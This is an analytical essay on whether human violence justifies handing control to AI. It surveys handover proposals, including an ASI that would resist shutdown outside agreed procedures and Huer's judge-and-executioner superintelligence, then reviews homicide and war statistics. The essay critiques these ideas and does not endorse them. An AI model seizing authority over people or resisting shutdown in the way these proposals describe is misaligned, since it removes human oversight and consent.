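# What trends in human violence imply for the argument that AI must take control

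## What does the argument from human violence to control by AI say?

The argument from human violence to control by AI is that people have shown, by killing one another in large numbers, that they cannot safely govern themselves, so an AI more capable than any person should keep the peace or rule. Control by AI means that an AI system has final, enforceable authority over human decisions, at least over the use of force. A government keeps control if it asks an AI system for advice and then makes up its own mind, but it has lost control, at least of its missiles, if an AI system can disable them against its will.

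The idea goes back at least to Isaac Asimov's story "The Evitable Conflict" (1950), in which Machines manage the world's economy so well that wars no longer have to happen. It has become a practical question because AI companies now expect to build artificial superintelligence (ASI), a system far beyond human ability in nearly every field. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, defines "handoverism" as the belief that humanity should give an all-powerful AI ultimate control over its future, and cites an estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the AI safety community supports it. The estimate comes from Teslo (2026), who published the essay *Handing over humanity* three weeks after moving to San Francisco, and it is better read as an impression than as a survey result.

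Supporters of a handover need not mention violence at all. An employee of a large AI company told Teslo that rule by a benevolent machine was not his preferred outcome, but that he could see no other once superintelligence existed. Other supporters simply trust a machine's judgement above a person's. The argument from violence is a separate one, with five steps:

1. People kill one another on a large scale.
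2. This killing shows that human self-government is failing, or that it will end in catastrophe.
3. A sufficiently capable AI system would do better.
4. No lesser remedy would be enough.
5. So an AI system should take control.

Nobody disputes that people kill one another on a large scale. Judging self-government on that basis requires either a standard for what counts as failure or a forecast of future violence. The claim that an AI system would do better is a prediction about machines that nobody has yet put in charge of anything comparable. The claim that nothing less than AI control would be enough requires ruling out treaties, police forces, arms control and AI systems that only advise. Someone could accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion, on the ground that doing a job better does not give anyone the right to take it without consent.

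### The argument in its plainest form

Jon Huer, a retired professor, asserts all five steps in a column for the Daily Hampshire Gazette, a Massachusetts newspaper. Huer says people think nothing of massacring one another and are ready to annihilate every creature on Earth many times over. He concludes that human rule leads to "a very certain nuclear holocaust or equally certain unbreathable air", whichever comes first. In his view, a superintelligence would rule more wisely than King Solomon because it will have read every book and absorbed every moral theory without inheriting human prejudice. He expects it to fix economic inequality, immigration and pollution as well as war. It would be judge, jury and executioner, and Huer says people should humbly accept the sentence if it banished humanity from the Earth.

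It is hard to tell how much of this Huer means. The column likens humanity to a single-cell amoeba, concedes only that people look prettier than robots, and ends with "Hmmmmm, I could be happy with ASI." It may be satire that mocks both human vanity and machine worship. Read as a serious argument, it gives no evidence for the forecast and places no condition on the machine's power, only on people, who must promise to behave.

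Huer also moves from massacres to the certainty of nuclear war within a few lines, as though the first established the second. Many writers who are more careful than Huer make the same jump, and the word "failing" makes it easy.

### Three meanings of "failing"

Someone who calls human self-government a failure may mean that violence is high, that it is rising, or that the risk of a single catastrophe is unacceptable. Any of these can be true without the others. A country's murder rate may still be very high after halving in a generation. A world with hardly any murders and no wars may still keep thousands of nuclear warheads ready to fire.

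Showing that the level of violence is high requires counts of the dead relative to population. It also requires a comparison, because a rate is high only relative to another rate, such as that of the safest countries or the rate there would have been under another form of government. A list of atrocities, however long, does not provide that comparison.

To establish a trend, researchers have to count the same kind of killing in the same way over a long period, then test whether the rise or fall is larger than chance would produce. The starting date matters a good deal, because a series that begins in the middle of a world war will slope downward almost regardless of what happens next.

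The risk of one enormous event can't be measured by counting, because the event has not happened. The evidence has to come instead from near misses, statistical models of how large past wars became, and judgements about weapons that may not exist yet. The reasoning relies mostly on two ideas from probability.

Annual risk is the probability that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. Small annual risks accumulate. An event with a constant annual risk of 1 per cent has a 50 per cent chance of happening within 69 years, and one with a constant annual risk of 0.01 per cent has the same chance within about 6,900 years.

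The most charitable reading of Huer's "very certain" holocaust is that any constant annual risk above zero makes the event almost certain eventually. On that reading, when it would happen matters far more than its near certainty, and the risk may not stay constant. If the annual risk started at 1 per cent and fell by 2 per cent of its value each year, the chance of the event ever happening would be about 39 per cent.

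A distribution is fat-tailed when a few extreme events make up much of the total, so averages from past data are misleading. Adding the tallest person alive to a crowd of a thousand barely changes the crowd's average height, but adding one world war to a list of a thousand small conflicts can multiply the average death toll. Several quiet decades are therefore weaker evidence about the danger of war than a similar quiet period would be about the danger of road accidents.

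Because of these differences, a reply to one claim may not answer another. Proof that killing has fallen for centuries would refute the claim that the trend is upward, but it would do little to weaken the case for fearing nuclear war. Likewise, murder statistics add little support to that case.

### A danger that does not depend on the average person

The most careful argument that the risk is unacceptable includes very little about how violent people usually are. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white (beneficial) and some grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Building an atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard and expensive to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if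 a battery, some glass and a piece of metal had been enough. In the optimistic version, many cities are lost and governments confiscate glass, raid homes and execute people for possessing the wrong materials.

The hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, people will eventually acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world sufficiently leaves what Bostrom calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". That condition has three features. States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99 per cent of people strongly oppose. The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems when vital security interests are at stake. And motives vary so widely that a few people, "the apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them too. Devastation means that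 at least 15 per cent of the world's population dies (more than a billion people today), or that world economic output falls by more than half for over a decade.

This danger can grow even as people become less violent. Suppose a million people have the means to destroy civilisation, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance of using it in any year. The chance that at least one of them does so within the year is about 63 per cent. If people become more peaceful and each person's chance halves, but the technology spreads to ten million people, the annual chance rises above 99 per cent, even though almost everyone is harmless in both cases.

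Bostrom also describes black balls that would be dangerous even without fanatics, such as a weapon that gives a decisive advantage to whichever state strikes first. The danger in these cases comes from governments with ordinary motives.

Bostrom treats the vulnerable world hypothesis as an open question, but thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. His general remedy is far stronger preventive policing and global governance, including real-time surveillance of the whole world for the weapons that are easiest to make. Human institutions might in principle do all of this, so the argument for control by AI needs the further premise that people could not carry out the surveillance well enough, or could not be trusted with the power it would give them.

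### From advice to rule

Writers who do add that step differ widely in how much control they want AI to have. Some want an AI system to advise while people decide, which is not control by AI. Others go further and want it to enforce rules that governments have agreed on, and others still would let it set the rules.

Eric Neyman's *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* (2025) takes a middle position. The name comes from the "night-watchman state", a term popularised by the philosopher Robert Nozick for a minimal government that protects people from force and theft and does little else. Neyman worries about the period when someone first builds superintelligence. If many people have access to powerful AI, small groups could carry out bioterrorism. If only one or two states have it, a rival that is falling behind might start a nuclear war rather than let an enemy gain a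 decisive advantage. Neyman proposes that a leading state, or preferably a coalition that includes the United States and China, build a superintelligence to prevent invasions, genocides and engineered pandemics. If an army were about to invade, the system would first announce that the invasion could not succeed. If the army went ahead, the system would destroy its weapons without injuring people. Ordinary police would still handle one-off murders.

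The conditions are demanding. Neyman assumes that researchers have basically solved alignment, the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue the aims its makers intend. The major powers would have to sign a document listing the system's duties and be able to verify that its builders trained it on that document and hid no back door in it. They could later amend its duties or retire it, but only by consensus. If countries refused to supply the system with force, it might work through diplomacy alone, which would make its role closer to an adviser's. If nobody fully trusts the alignment of AI systems, Neyman's fallback is a conventional treaty under which states develop AI gradually and inspect one another's training.

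Neyman's proposal goes on to add more duties. The system would also block or audit rival superintelligences, improve itself, resist any shutdown outside the agreed procedure, stop countries from claiming distant parts of space too early, and prevent extortion in negotiations between states. Deciding what counts as extortion is very different from stopping tanks at a border. A reader who commented on the proposal argued that states now bargain knowing that war is available as a last resort, so if war were banned, it would matter a great deal what replaced it, and the powers might have to settle that before they agreed to anything. Parekh (2026), in *AI: 'Handoverism'. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?*, illustrates the debate with a slider that starts at human control and has "Night Watchman" as the fourth of five stops, next to "God". The placing is defensible, because a system that can defeat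 any army and protects itself from being switched off holds enormous power even if it has few duties.

The computer scientist Ben Goertzel (2011) asks for more in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, starting from five premises: (1) halting technological progress is impractical; (2) progress lets individuals and small groups do more and more damage with less skill and money; (3) people are losing the ability to monitor dangerous technology; (4) an "AI Nanny" would be much easier to build than a machine that could safely bring about the Singularity, the point at which machines more intelligent than people transform the world at great speed; and (5) permanent limits on technology are undesirable. Goertzel appeals to human nature when he compares the Nanny to the state. He thinks both are offensive but necessary, since without governments armed gangs would impose something worse.

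Goertzel's Nanny would be about as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes. It would have worldwide surveillance and a huge force of robots, and its mandate would cover disease, involuntary death and scarcity as well as dangerous inventions. It would be strongly inhibited from doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew of it beforehand, though it would predict their views rather than hold a vote. It would also have to cede control after 200 years. Goertzel compares it to a nanny who leaves once the children have grown up, but in his list of goals it hands control to a more intelligent AI, not back to people. A later version of the proposal, in *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (Goertzel, 2012), includes the option of delaying the Singularity forever.

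The most damaging objection is to the premise that a Nanny is the easier machine to build. Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon suggested in a paper, summarised on the discussion site LessWrong, that making a safe Nanny means solving most or all of the problems of making any powerful AI safe. Goertzel's partial answer is that the Nanny would be barred from rapidly rewriting itself, so its builders avoid the problem of keeping its goals stable while it does so. They would still have to give it the right goals to begin with, and Goertzel concedes that this has no perfect solution. He expected the task to be manageable for systems whose programmers write the goals out explicitly, and harder for systems whose designers barely understand their inner workings. The leading AI systems of 2026 are trained neural networks, which are much closer to the harder case. Goertzel answers only "Oops" to the question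 of what happens if somebody finds a fatal flaw after the Nanny is running.

*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs*, by the pseudonymous philosophy writer Bentham's Bulldog (2026), goes further and argues that AI systems should make nearly all high-stakes decisions. It argues that developers could make AI systems more virtuous than evolution made people, that the systems will be more intelligent, and that they will decide faster, which matters when technology changes very quickly. The handover might happen gradually, with AI systems gaining political rights and eventually outnumbering human voters. Human violence plays almost no part in this argument, so evidence about trends in war and murder does little to support or undermine it.

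Bentham's Bulldog sets six conditions for letting AI systems take over most decisions, none of which requires that people be able to take the decisions back. There must be strong evidence that the systems have no hidden hostile motives. They must be good at moral philosophy and willing to change their values for good reasons. Their wants must otherwise be stable, which the essay says is not true of current systems. They must be immensely more intelligent than people, and they must have proved themselves on smaller tasks, such as running a company. Before the handover, there must be a period in which people still make the large decisions, mostly in consultation with AI.

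The proposals that give AI the most control are Huer's judge and executioner and one by the essayist Scott Alexander, which Teslo quotes. Alexander would let a godlike AI arrange the world as it saw fit if people were first satisfied that it was fully aligned. Teslo doubts that anyone could ever establish such alignment.

Neyman, Bentham's Bulldog and Alexander all make the handover conditional on strong grounds for trusting the AI. The condition is sensible, but once a proposal assumes a superintelligence that reliably has the goals its makers intended, it nearly follows that the AI would keep the peace better than people. The open question is then whether anyone can build such a system, and human violence is no evidence about that. Goertzel sets no such condition. He accepts that a Nanny would carry risks, advises people to get a feel for it before they give it too much power, and judges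 it by whether it would be better than the alternatives. That comparison still requires an estimate of how dangerous the Nanny itself would be.

### How much the violence could support

Even if "failing" were the right word, the killing would support AI control only over whatever does the killing. Huer's programme for immigration and inequality needs a separate argument, as does Goertzel's for disease and scarcity. The proposals also differ in which kinds of violence are relevant. Neyman leaves ordinary murder to national police, so the case for his system depends directly on the chance of a war between great powers and hardly at all on the homicide rate. Huer's indictment covers all killing, so the homicide rate is relevant to it.

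People who argue for a handover give the least attention to the premise that nothing less would be enough. Bostrom lists several smaller measures that would give partial protection, including background checks for staff in some biology laboratories and restricting DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies. Neyman's fallback treaty is another. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, has rejected handover, and that the researcher Boaz Barak wants people to keep control by using trusted AI systems to monitor and restrain the others. Mowshowitz still knows of only one plan that is neither a handover nor at least as bad as one, which is not to build superintelligence.

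That point concerns the danger from AI itself, and it also applies to part of Neyman's case. The night watchman would guard against some dangers that exist only because states are racing to build superintelligence, such as a nuclear strike by a state that is losing. This part of the case depends more on the race than on any general human tendency to kill, and stopping the race would answer it without putting an AI in charge.

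## Is everyday killing falling, and what brought it down?

Homicide has become far rarer in Europe since the Middle Ages, and the world rate has fallen slowly since 2015. Researchers usually give the number of victims per 100,000 people in a year. The criminologist Manuel Eisner (2003), in *Long-Term Historical Trends in Violent Crime*, joined about 390 local estimates from more than ninety publications to the national statistics that most European countries began keeping in the nineteenth century. The averages are:

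| Period | Homicides per 100,000 people a year, Europe |
|---|---|
| 13th and 14th centuries | 32 |
| 15th century | 41 |
| 16th century | 19 |
| 17th century | 11 |
| 18th century | 3.2 |
| 19th century | 2.6 |
| 20th century | 1.4 |

The fall started at different times in different countries. England and the Netherlands probably came first, and Sweden followed between the early seventeenth and mid-eighteenth centuries. Italy's rate was still about 12 in the third quarter of the nineteenth century, when England's was 1.6. Most European countries reached their lowest known rates around 1950, but England's then rose from 0.7 to 1.2 by the last quarter of the twentieth century.

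The early figures are rough. In 1278 royal judges in London recorded 145 killings since their last visit 25 years before, or about six a year. That is about 15 per 100,000 people if London had 40,000 inhabitants, and half that if it had 80,000. Estimates for small towns are even rougher. An estimate of 110 per 100,000 for fourteenth-century Oxford is based on four years of records from a town of about 6,000 people.

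Court records understate past homicide, which hides part of the fall. Early courts missed many killers, and in Amsterdam perhaps only one homicide in ten led to a suspect in court. Better medicine exaggerates the fall, because doctors now save people who would once have died of their wounds. Eisner cites evidence that about half of homicide victims in mid-nineteenth-century New York lived for more than a day, and modern treatment could have saved most of those. But even if modern medicine had halved the medieval homicide rate, the rate would still have been more than ten times the twentieth-century average.

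Some historians reject the medieval figures altogether. They object that researchers have thrown out years with few killings because they judged the records incomplete, and have used one population figure for decades that included the Black Death. The fall in the seventeenth and eighteenth centuries is harder to dispute, because places such as Kent, Amsterdam and Stockholm kept better records.

### Killing in societies without states

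If governments brought killing down, people without governments should kill one another more often. Scholars have disagreed about whether they do ever since Thomas Hobbes described life without a state as violent and Jean-Jacques Rousseau described it as fairly peaceful. Rutar (2024) sets out the modern evidence on both sides in *Establishing an inverted U-shaped pattern of violence and war*.

Steven Pinker, Azar Gat and others who side with Hobbes hold that war is far older than the state and was deadlier without it. Across 29 non-state societies for which anthropologists have figures, violence of all kinds killed an average of 488 people per 100,000 a year. Wars and massacres killed about 19 per 100,000 a year worldwide between 1400 and 2000, and for much of that time Europe's murder rate was roughly 13 per 100,000 a year.

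Douglas Fry, Brian Ferguson and other critics reply that the 29 societies are the wrong sample because they include settled farmers and mounted hunters, whereas most people in prehistory probably lived in small nomadic bands. Colonists and alcohol caused some of the deaths. Archaeologists have also found few traces of fighting between groups before people began to settle.

Rutar's recalculation partly supports both sides. Adding ten societies and removing infanticides and suicides lowers the average to 378, and counting only nomadic foragers lowers it to about 122. Skeletons show a similar pattern. Rutar uses 2022 work by Halstead and Thomson, who found signs of violent death in 1.7 per cent of almost 13,000 skeletons from before farming and in 5.2 per cent of almost 12,000 from early farming societies. After correcting for wounds that leave no mark on bone, they put the annual rates of violent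 death at about 103 and 277 per 100,000. Rutar concludes that killing was moderate among nomads, rose steeply as people settled, and fell again under states.

That conclusion could still change. Gat argues that Aboriginal Australia, where people lived as foragers until British colonisation, was violent and warlike, but Fry disputes this. Manvir Singh and Luke Glowacki suspect that many prehistoric foragers lived in larger, more settled and less equal groups than the nomads anthropologists have studied.

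All of these estimates are well above the usual rates in modern states, which supports Hobbes. But the absence of a state can't explain why the early farmers killed one another roughly three times as often as the nomads, since neither group had one.

### Homicide rates today

The UN Statistics Division's *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026* (2026) puts the world homicide rate at 5.1 per 100,000 people in 2024, or more than 400,000 deaths, based on figures compiled by the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC). The rate stayed near 6 for the decade before 2015 and has fallen by 14 per cent since.

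The regional differences are much larger than that. Latin America and the Caribbean had a rate of 19.3 in 2024, and sub-Saharan Africa had 11.7. Together these two regions have slightly less than a quarter of the world's people but almost two thirds of its homicide victims. The rate was 4.9 in Northern Africa and Western Asia, and 0.9 in Eastern and South-Eastern Asia. UN Statistics Division's *Peace, justice and strong institutions* gives a rate of 2.8 for Central and Southern Asia. The sub-Saharan figure is uncertain because several countries supply little data.

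Poverty accounts for little of the variation in homicide rates between countries. Lumistats' *Correlation Explorer*, which uses World Bank data, gives a correlation of -0.22 between homicide and income per head across 105 countries in 2022, so income would account for only about 5 per cent of the variation in a straight-line fit. Jamaica had 53.1 homicides per 100,000 people that year, according to Lumistats' *Homicide Rate by Country*. Albania, with about as many people and a similar income per head, has a rate of around 2.

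These gaps in homicide rates give us a standard for judging whether humans have failed to control violence. If the whole world had the rate of Eastern and South-Eastern Asia, it would have over 80% fewer homicides. Most of the world does badly by that standard, but the countries that set it have ordinary human governments.

### The American fall and its disputed causes

The FBI's *UCR Summary of Reported Crimes in the Nation, 2025* (2026) estimates that murders in the United States fell by 18.1 per cent in 2025, to a rate of 4.1 per 100,000 people. That matches 1955 and 1956 as the lowest rate since the bureau's estimates began in 1936. The rate had jumped from 5.0 in 2019 to 6.6 in 2020, the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, and was still 6.6 in 2022. Preliminary figures for the first half of 2026 show murders down by a further 23 per cent.

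Whether 2025 had the lowest U.S. murder rate on record depends on the dataset. *U.S. murder rate approaches a record low* (Kaste, 2026) cites the crime analyst Jeff Asher, who said that death records from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention show slightly lower homicide rates for a few years in the 1950s. The American rate is still about twice Canada's, which is 1.9 per 100,000 people.

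Criminologists disagree about what caused the fall. Gary Ernsdorff, a prosecutor in the Seattle area, thinks life may simply have returned to normal after closed schools and lost jobs left people idle. Jerry Ratcliffe of the University of Pennsylvania points out that other developed countries went through the pandemic without a similar rise in crime. He attributes the rise to the upheaval after the police murder of George Floyd in 2020, when police forces pulled back from the targeted methods they had used since the 1990s, and the fall to the return of those methods.

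In *American homicides on track for lowest level in more than a century* (Riddle, 2026), John Roman of the University of Chicago emphasises federal pandemic funds, which paid for teachers and social workers who work with the young people most at risk. He also says Americans are buying fewer illegal drugs. Adam Gelb, who heads the Council on Criminal Justice, a think tank, notes that murder is falling in cities with very different policing, prosecution and housing. That counts against any purely local explanation, but it is consistent with both Ratcliffe's and Roman's, since police pulled back and federal money arrived across much of the country.

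Asher thinks that none of the proposed causes accounts for the whole fall. In The Week's *A murder mystery*, he says that poverty and the supply of guns can't explain it either, because "We didn't fix any of those things." The choice of starting year may explain part of the puzzle. Ernesto Lopez, who led a study of 40 cities for the Council on Criminal Justice, suggested in CBS News' *Murders plummeted more than 20% in U.S. last year* (2026) that rates may be following a long downward trend with occasional spikes. The 2025 rate is only about 7 per cent below the FBI's 2014 estimate of 4.4, so the spike may need more explanation than the recovery.

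In *US Homicide in Historical Perspective*, the historian Randolph Roth (2024) argues that Americans kill one another less when they regard their government as legitimate, feel some kinship with their fellow citizens and accept their place in society. This fits some long swings in American homicide, but it is not obvious that Americans came to trust their government or one another more between 2022 and 2025, when murder fell quickly.

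Specialists with good data can't agree on why murder fell by a fifth in one year, so nobody should be very confident about why it fell by more than nine tenths over five centuries.

### Why past averages are a fair guide to homicide

People can forecast homicide without knowing its causes because the total is made up of many small and mostly separate events. Police agencies that sent the FBI detailed reports for 2025 recorded 14,365 homicide incidents with 15,522 victims, or about 1.08 victims per incident. These counts include negligent and justifiable killings as well as murder. A massacre of a hundred people would add less than 1 per cent to the year's total.

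Chance mostly cancels out in a sum like this. If 14,000 killings a year were independent of one another, luck would typically move the total by about 118 (the square root of 14,000), or less than 1 per cent. A fall of 18 per cent is far too large to be luck, so something that affects many killings at once must have changed.

Such shared causes make forecasts less accurate than they would be if killings were independent of one another, but the forecasts still have some use. Predicting that each year's American murder rate would match the previous year's would have been accurate to within about 5 per cent in roughly half the years from 2007 to 2025. The largest error would have been in 2020, when the rate was 32 per cent higher than the year before.

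Organised crime weakens the pattern, since one gang feud can cause hundreds of connected killings. According to UNODC's *Fifty-two people lost their lives to homicide globally every hour in 2021*, gangs and other criminal groups account for about 22 per cent of homicides worldwide and half of those in the Americas, and competition between them has caused sudden jumps in Haiti and Ecuador. Even so, the world homicide rate has stayed between about 5 and 6 per 100,000 people for two decades. War deaths are harder to predict because the sizes of wars follow a fat-tailed distribution, so a forecast based on twenty quiet years could be wrong by a factor of a hundred.

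### The Leviathan explanation

The best-known explanation for the long fall in European killing comes from Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651). Hobbes argued that without a common power to keep them in check, people attack for gain, strike first out of fear, and fight to protect their reputations. A state that punishes attackers leaves people less to gain from attacking. Once people expect fewer attacks, they have less reason to strike first or to build a reputation for revenge. Pinker's *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) treats this state monopoly on force as a main cause of the decline in violence. In the 1930s, the sociologist Norbert Elias added a psychological step. He argued that as kings disarmed their nobles and trade made people depend on one another, self-control became more useful and gradually turned into a habit.

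Eisner's history includes a good deal of evidence consistent with the idea that states reduced killing by suppressing private revenge. In late fourteenth-century Zurich, a butcher stabbed another butcher for insulting his family, paid the victim's relatives and went on living respectably. By about 1530 the city had stopped treating the defence of honour as a legitimate reason to kill. Across continental Europe in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, judges took over cases that families had once settled by payment or revenge. The decline was mostly in killings from public fights between men, and killing by the upper classes fell the most, which is roughly the pattern we would expect if this explanation were right.

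The geography of the decline fits this explanation much less well. Homicide fell early in the Low Countries, which never had a strong central government. It also fell in England, which had few armed men to enforce the law. Italian cities had as many as one policeman for every 145 inhabitants but remained violent. Roth found that the fall in New England between 1630 and 1800 followed growing solidarity among Protestant colonists, united partly by wars against Native Americans and the French, rather than stronger courts or better policing. Eisner concludes that falling homicide was associated more with trust and legitimacy than with coercion.

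A defender of Hobbes could fairly answer that governments in the violent places never had a real monopoly on force. Several in Latin America, for example, share their cities with armed gangs. But this doesn't explain how England reduced killing with so little force when Italian cities used so much and failed. Effective courts probably did reduce killing, and they seem to have worked best where people accepted their authority.

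### What the explanation implies for a world enforcer

Supporters of control by AI can take Leviathan as a model. They can argue that states have no common power above them, much as people had none before government, so a machine strong enough to punish any aggressor would do for states what the state did for individuals. European history gives them a reason to want such a machine, because order at home did not prevent war abroad. Over the same centuries that homicide fell in Europe, governments there built large professional armies. By Rutar's figures, deaths in conflict worldwide peaked at about 164 per 100,000 a year in the first half of the seventeenth century and at 175 in the first half of the twentieth, when homicide in much of western Europe was close to its lowest.

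Getting from there to an AI enforcer requires assuming that the lack of a common power causes war. Realist scholars of international relations hold something close to this. Their critics think war depends more on what states are like inside, and Rutar's figures give the critics some support. Between 1400 and 2000, the death rate from conflict ranged from about 1 to 175, yet there was never a world government. Its constant absence can't explain such large changes, although it may still be what makes war possible. Hobbes did not call for a world sovereign. He thought that rulers' constant readiness for war did less harm than lawlessness among individuals, because it protected their subjects' work.

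The analogy is also weak in practice, because police can arrest a murderer at little risk to the city, but nobody can arrest a nuclear-armed state that safely. Neyman's night watchman avoids this problem only because it is assumed to be a machine that could destroy an army's weapons without hurting anyone. And if legitimacy explains much of the fall in killing in Europe, overwhelming force would not be enough. An enforcer that one country imposed on the rest might have no more legitimacy than the Italian police. In that case, Neyman's requirement that the great powers consent makes more sense than Huer's judge and executioner. Any enforcer would also have to be safer than past holders of great power, since governments have killed far more people than any murderer could.

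The same history can also support the case against control by AI. People built the courts, police forces and habits that reduced killing, with no superior intelligence supervising them. This counts against control by AI only if institutions caused a good part of the fall, and if people can do something similar between states, through treaties or alliances, or keep the peace some other way. Pinker believes that war between states has also declined since 1945, but that is a separate and more disputed claim. People would also need enough time. Europe took about five centuries to bring its homicide rate down from 41 to 1.4 per 100,000 people a year, and it could survive many failures along the way because each one killed only a few people, whereas a nuclear war would not allow that kind of trial and error.

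## Is war becoming more common or more deadly?

In 2025 the world had more armed conflicts than in any other year since records began in 1946, but they killed far fewer people than the wars of the early 1950s did. Deaths fell unevenly for about half a century after the Korean War and have risen sharply since 2020.

### How researchers count wars

Most of the recent figures come from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), a Swedish research group that estimates deaths from news reports and other open sources. It divides organised violence into three kinds. State-based conflict is fighting in which at least one side is a government and at least 25 people die in battle in a year. UCDP calls it a war once battle deaths reach 1,000 in a year. Non-state conflict is fighting between organised groups such as drug cartels. One-sided violence is the deliberate killing of civilians by a government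 or an organised group.

The number of wars depends largely on how many deaths a conflict must cause to be counted. UCDP recorded 65 state-based conflicts in 2025, but only 13 of them reached 1,000 deaths. The Correlates of War project, whose list of wars goes back to 1816, has used the 1,000-death threshold since the 1960s. The School for a Culture of Peace, a research centre in Barcelona, has its own definition of armed conflict. Its report *Alert 2026!* (2026) lists 40 conflicts for 2025, three more than for 2024.

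Datasets also disagree about whose deaths to include. UCDP's battle deaths include civilians killed in the fighting, for example by shelling, as Our World in Data's *Deaths in state-based conflicts by region* (2026) explains. Correlates of War counts only members of the armed forces and groups involved. Telling civilians from combatants is often guesswork, and *Organized violence 1989–2024* (Davies, Pettersson and colleagues, 2025) describes how hard it is in gang violence and in cities under bombardment.

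These counts exclude people who die of hunger or disease because of a war, who may far outnumber the people counted. *The Scourge of War* (2026), a review essay, cites a UN estimate of 377,000 deaths from all causes in Yemen's war. It also cites the International Rescue Committee's estimate of at least five million excess deaths in the Democratic Republic of Congo since 1998, about twenty times UCDP's total for the whole world in 2025.

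Excess deaths are those beyond the number researchers would have expected without the war, so the estimate depends heavily on that expected number. In a country of 50 million people, underestimating the normal death rate by one per 1,000 wrongly attributes 50,000 extra deaths to the war each year. Direct deaths are easier to compare across decades, but they leave out much of the harm. According to Our World in Data's *War and Peace*, more than 37 million people have died while fighting in wars since 1800. Adding civilians, hunger, disease and smaller conflicts brings the toll for the twentieth century alone to around 110 million.

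### The figures for 2025

Uppsala University's *UCDP: record number of conflicts between states* reports 65 state-based conflicts in 2025, the most in UCDP's records, and 13 wars, the most since 1992. Eight of the conflicts were between states, up from two in 2023. Organised violence of all kinds killed about 244,600 people, making 2025 the second deadliest year since 1994. At least 94,700 of them died in the war between Russia and Ukraine.

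The Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) uses the same data as UCDP, so their figures differ mainly in rounding and labels. In PRIO's *Conflict Trends*, Siri Aas Rustad (2026) reports about 153,000 deaths in state-based conflict, 14,500 in non-state conflict and 76,500 in one-sided violence. Rustad rounds the total to 245,000 and calls them all battle-related deaths, although nearly a third were civilians whom governments or armed groups killed deliberately. PRIO ranks 2025 as the third deadliest year since the end of the Cold War, while UCDP ranks it second, because only PRIO's ranking includes 1994.

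A count of conflicts gives a border clash with 30 dead the same weight as the war in Ukraine. According to UCDP figures reported in *Conflicts are on the rise globally* (Bartlett, 2026), the deadliest state-based conflicts after Ukraine were the war between Israel and Hamas, with 14,400 deaths, and the fighting between Sudan's government and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces, with 12,200. These three conflicts account for almost 80 per cent of deaths in state-based conflict. The other 62 killed an average of about 500 people each, so a record number of conflicts could easily have occurred in a year with fairly few deaths.

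*Global trends in armed conflict*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), puts deaths at 238,000 in 2025, down from 249,000, whereas UCDP's total rose by 31 per cent from 187,000. SIPRI uses a different source, the Armed Conflict Location and Event Data project, and most of the disagreement about the trend comes from Sudan. In its yearbook summary, SIPRI (2026) attributes 18,447 deaths to Sudan and warns that other sources suggest higher tolls for some conflicts. PRIO's report puts the death toll from the massacres at the Sudanese city of El Fasher alone at around 60,000, according to The Week's *2025 saw most wars since WWII* (2026).

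Without those killings, the two sources would show nearly the same trend. In UCDP's data, deaths from one-sided violence rose by about 62,000 between 2024 and 2025, while total deaths rose by about 58,000, so deaths in fighting must have fallen slightly.

The lists of conflicts between states also differ, but both doubled in length from 2024 to 2025, SIPRI's from three to six and UCDP's from four to eight. Both include Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, India and Pakistan, Afghanistan and Pakistan, and Cambodia and Thailand. SIPRI adds Rwanda's conflict with the Democratic Republic of Congo, while UCDP adds Israel's conflicts in Syria and Yemen and the American and British campaign against Yemen's Houthis. SIPRI treats the Houthis as a non-state group, and UCDP evidently treats them as Yemen's government.

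First estimates can change a good deal. Davies and colleagues originally recorded almost 160,000 deaths for 2024, about 27,000 fewer than UCDP now estimates for that year. There is no comparable total for 2026 yet, and the next annual update is due in mid-2027. At least one large new war between states has already begun in 2026. Haggag (2026), in *Reflections on the challenges of systemic disruption*, dates the full-scale war of the United States and Israel with Iran to February. In June, UCDP's researchers told Bartlett that the rise in conflicts looked likely to continue.

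The same researchers link the rise to the United States turning against the international order it built after 1945. But Therése Pettersson, who co-wrote the UCDP study, said that the data cannot show that any particular American policy caused the rise, and that it began before the current administration.

### The series since 1946

The long series covers only state-based conflict, because UCDP's figures for the other two kinds of violence start in 1989. The comparable figure for 2025 is therefore 153,000, not 244,600. For the years before 1989, Our World in Data uses an older PRIO dataset with very similar definitions but somewhat different coding practices, so small differences between figures from before and after that date mean little.

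HumanProgress' *Battle death rate is declining* reports that the death rate peaked at 23 per 100,000 people during the Korean War, fell to about 2 in the late 1950s and climbed to about 10 in the late 1960s, during the Vietnam War. The table below multiplies those rates by world population to get the death tolls for the late 1950s and late 1960s. Its Korean War figure is a round half a million deaths a year, and its 2022 figure is from PRIO.

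| Period | Deaths a year in state-based conflict | World population | Deaths per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst of the Korean War | about 500,000 | 2.5 billion | 20 |
| Late 1950s | about 60,000 | 2.9 billion | 2 |
| Late 1960s | about 350,000 | 3.5 billion | 10 |
| 2022 | 237,000 | 8.0 billion | 3.0 |
| 2025 | 153,000 | 8.2 billion | 1.9 |

Whether war deaths have fallen since the early Cold War depends on which year is used for comparison. Deaths in 2025 were about 70 per cent lower than at the worst of the Korean War, and the rate per person was about 90 per cent lower. But deaths were two and a half times as high as in the late 1950s, and the rate was about the same.

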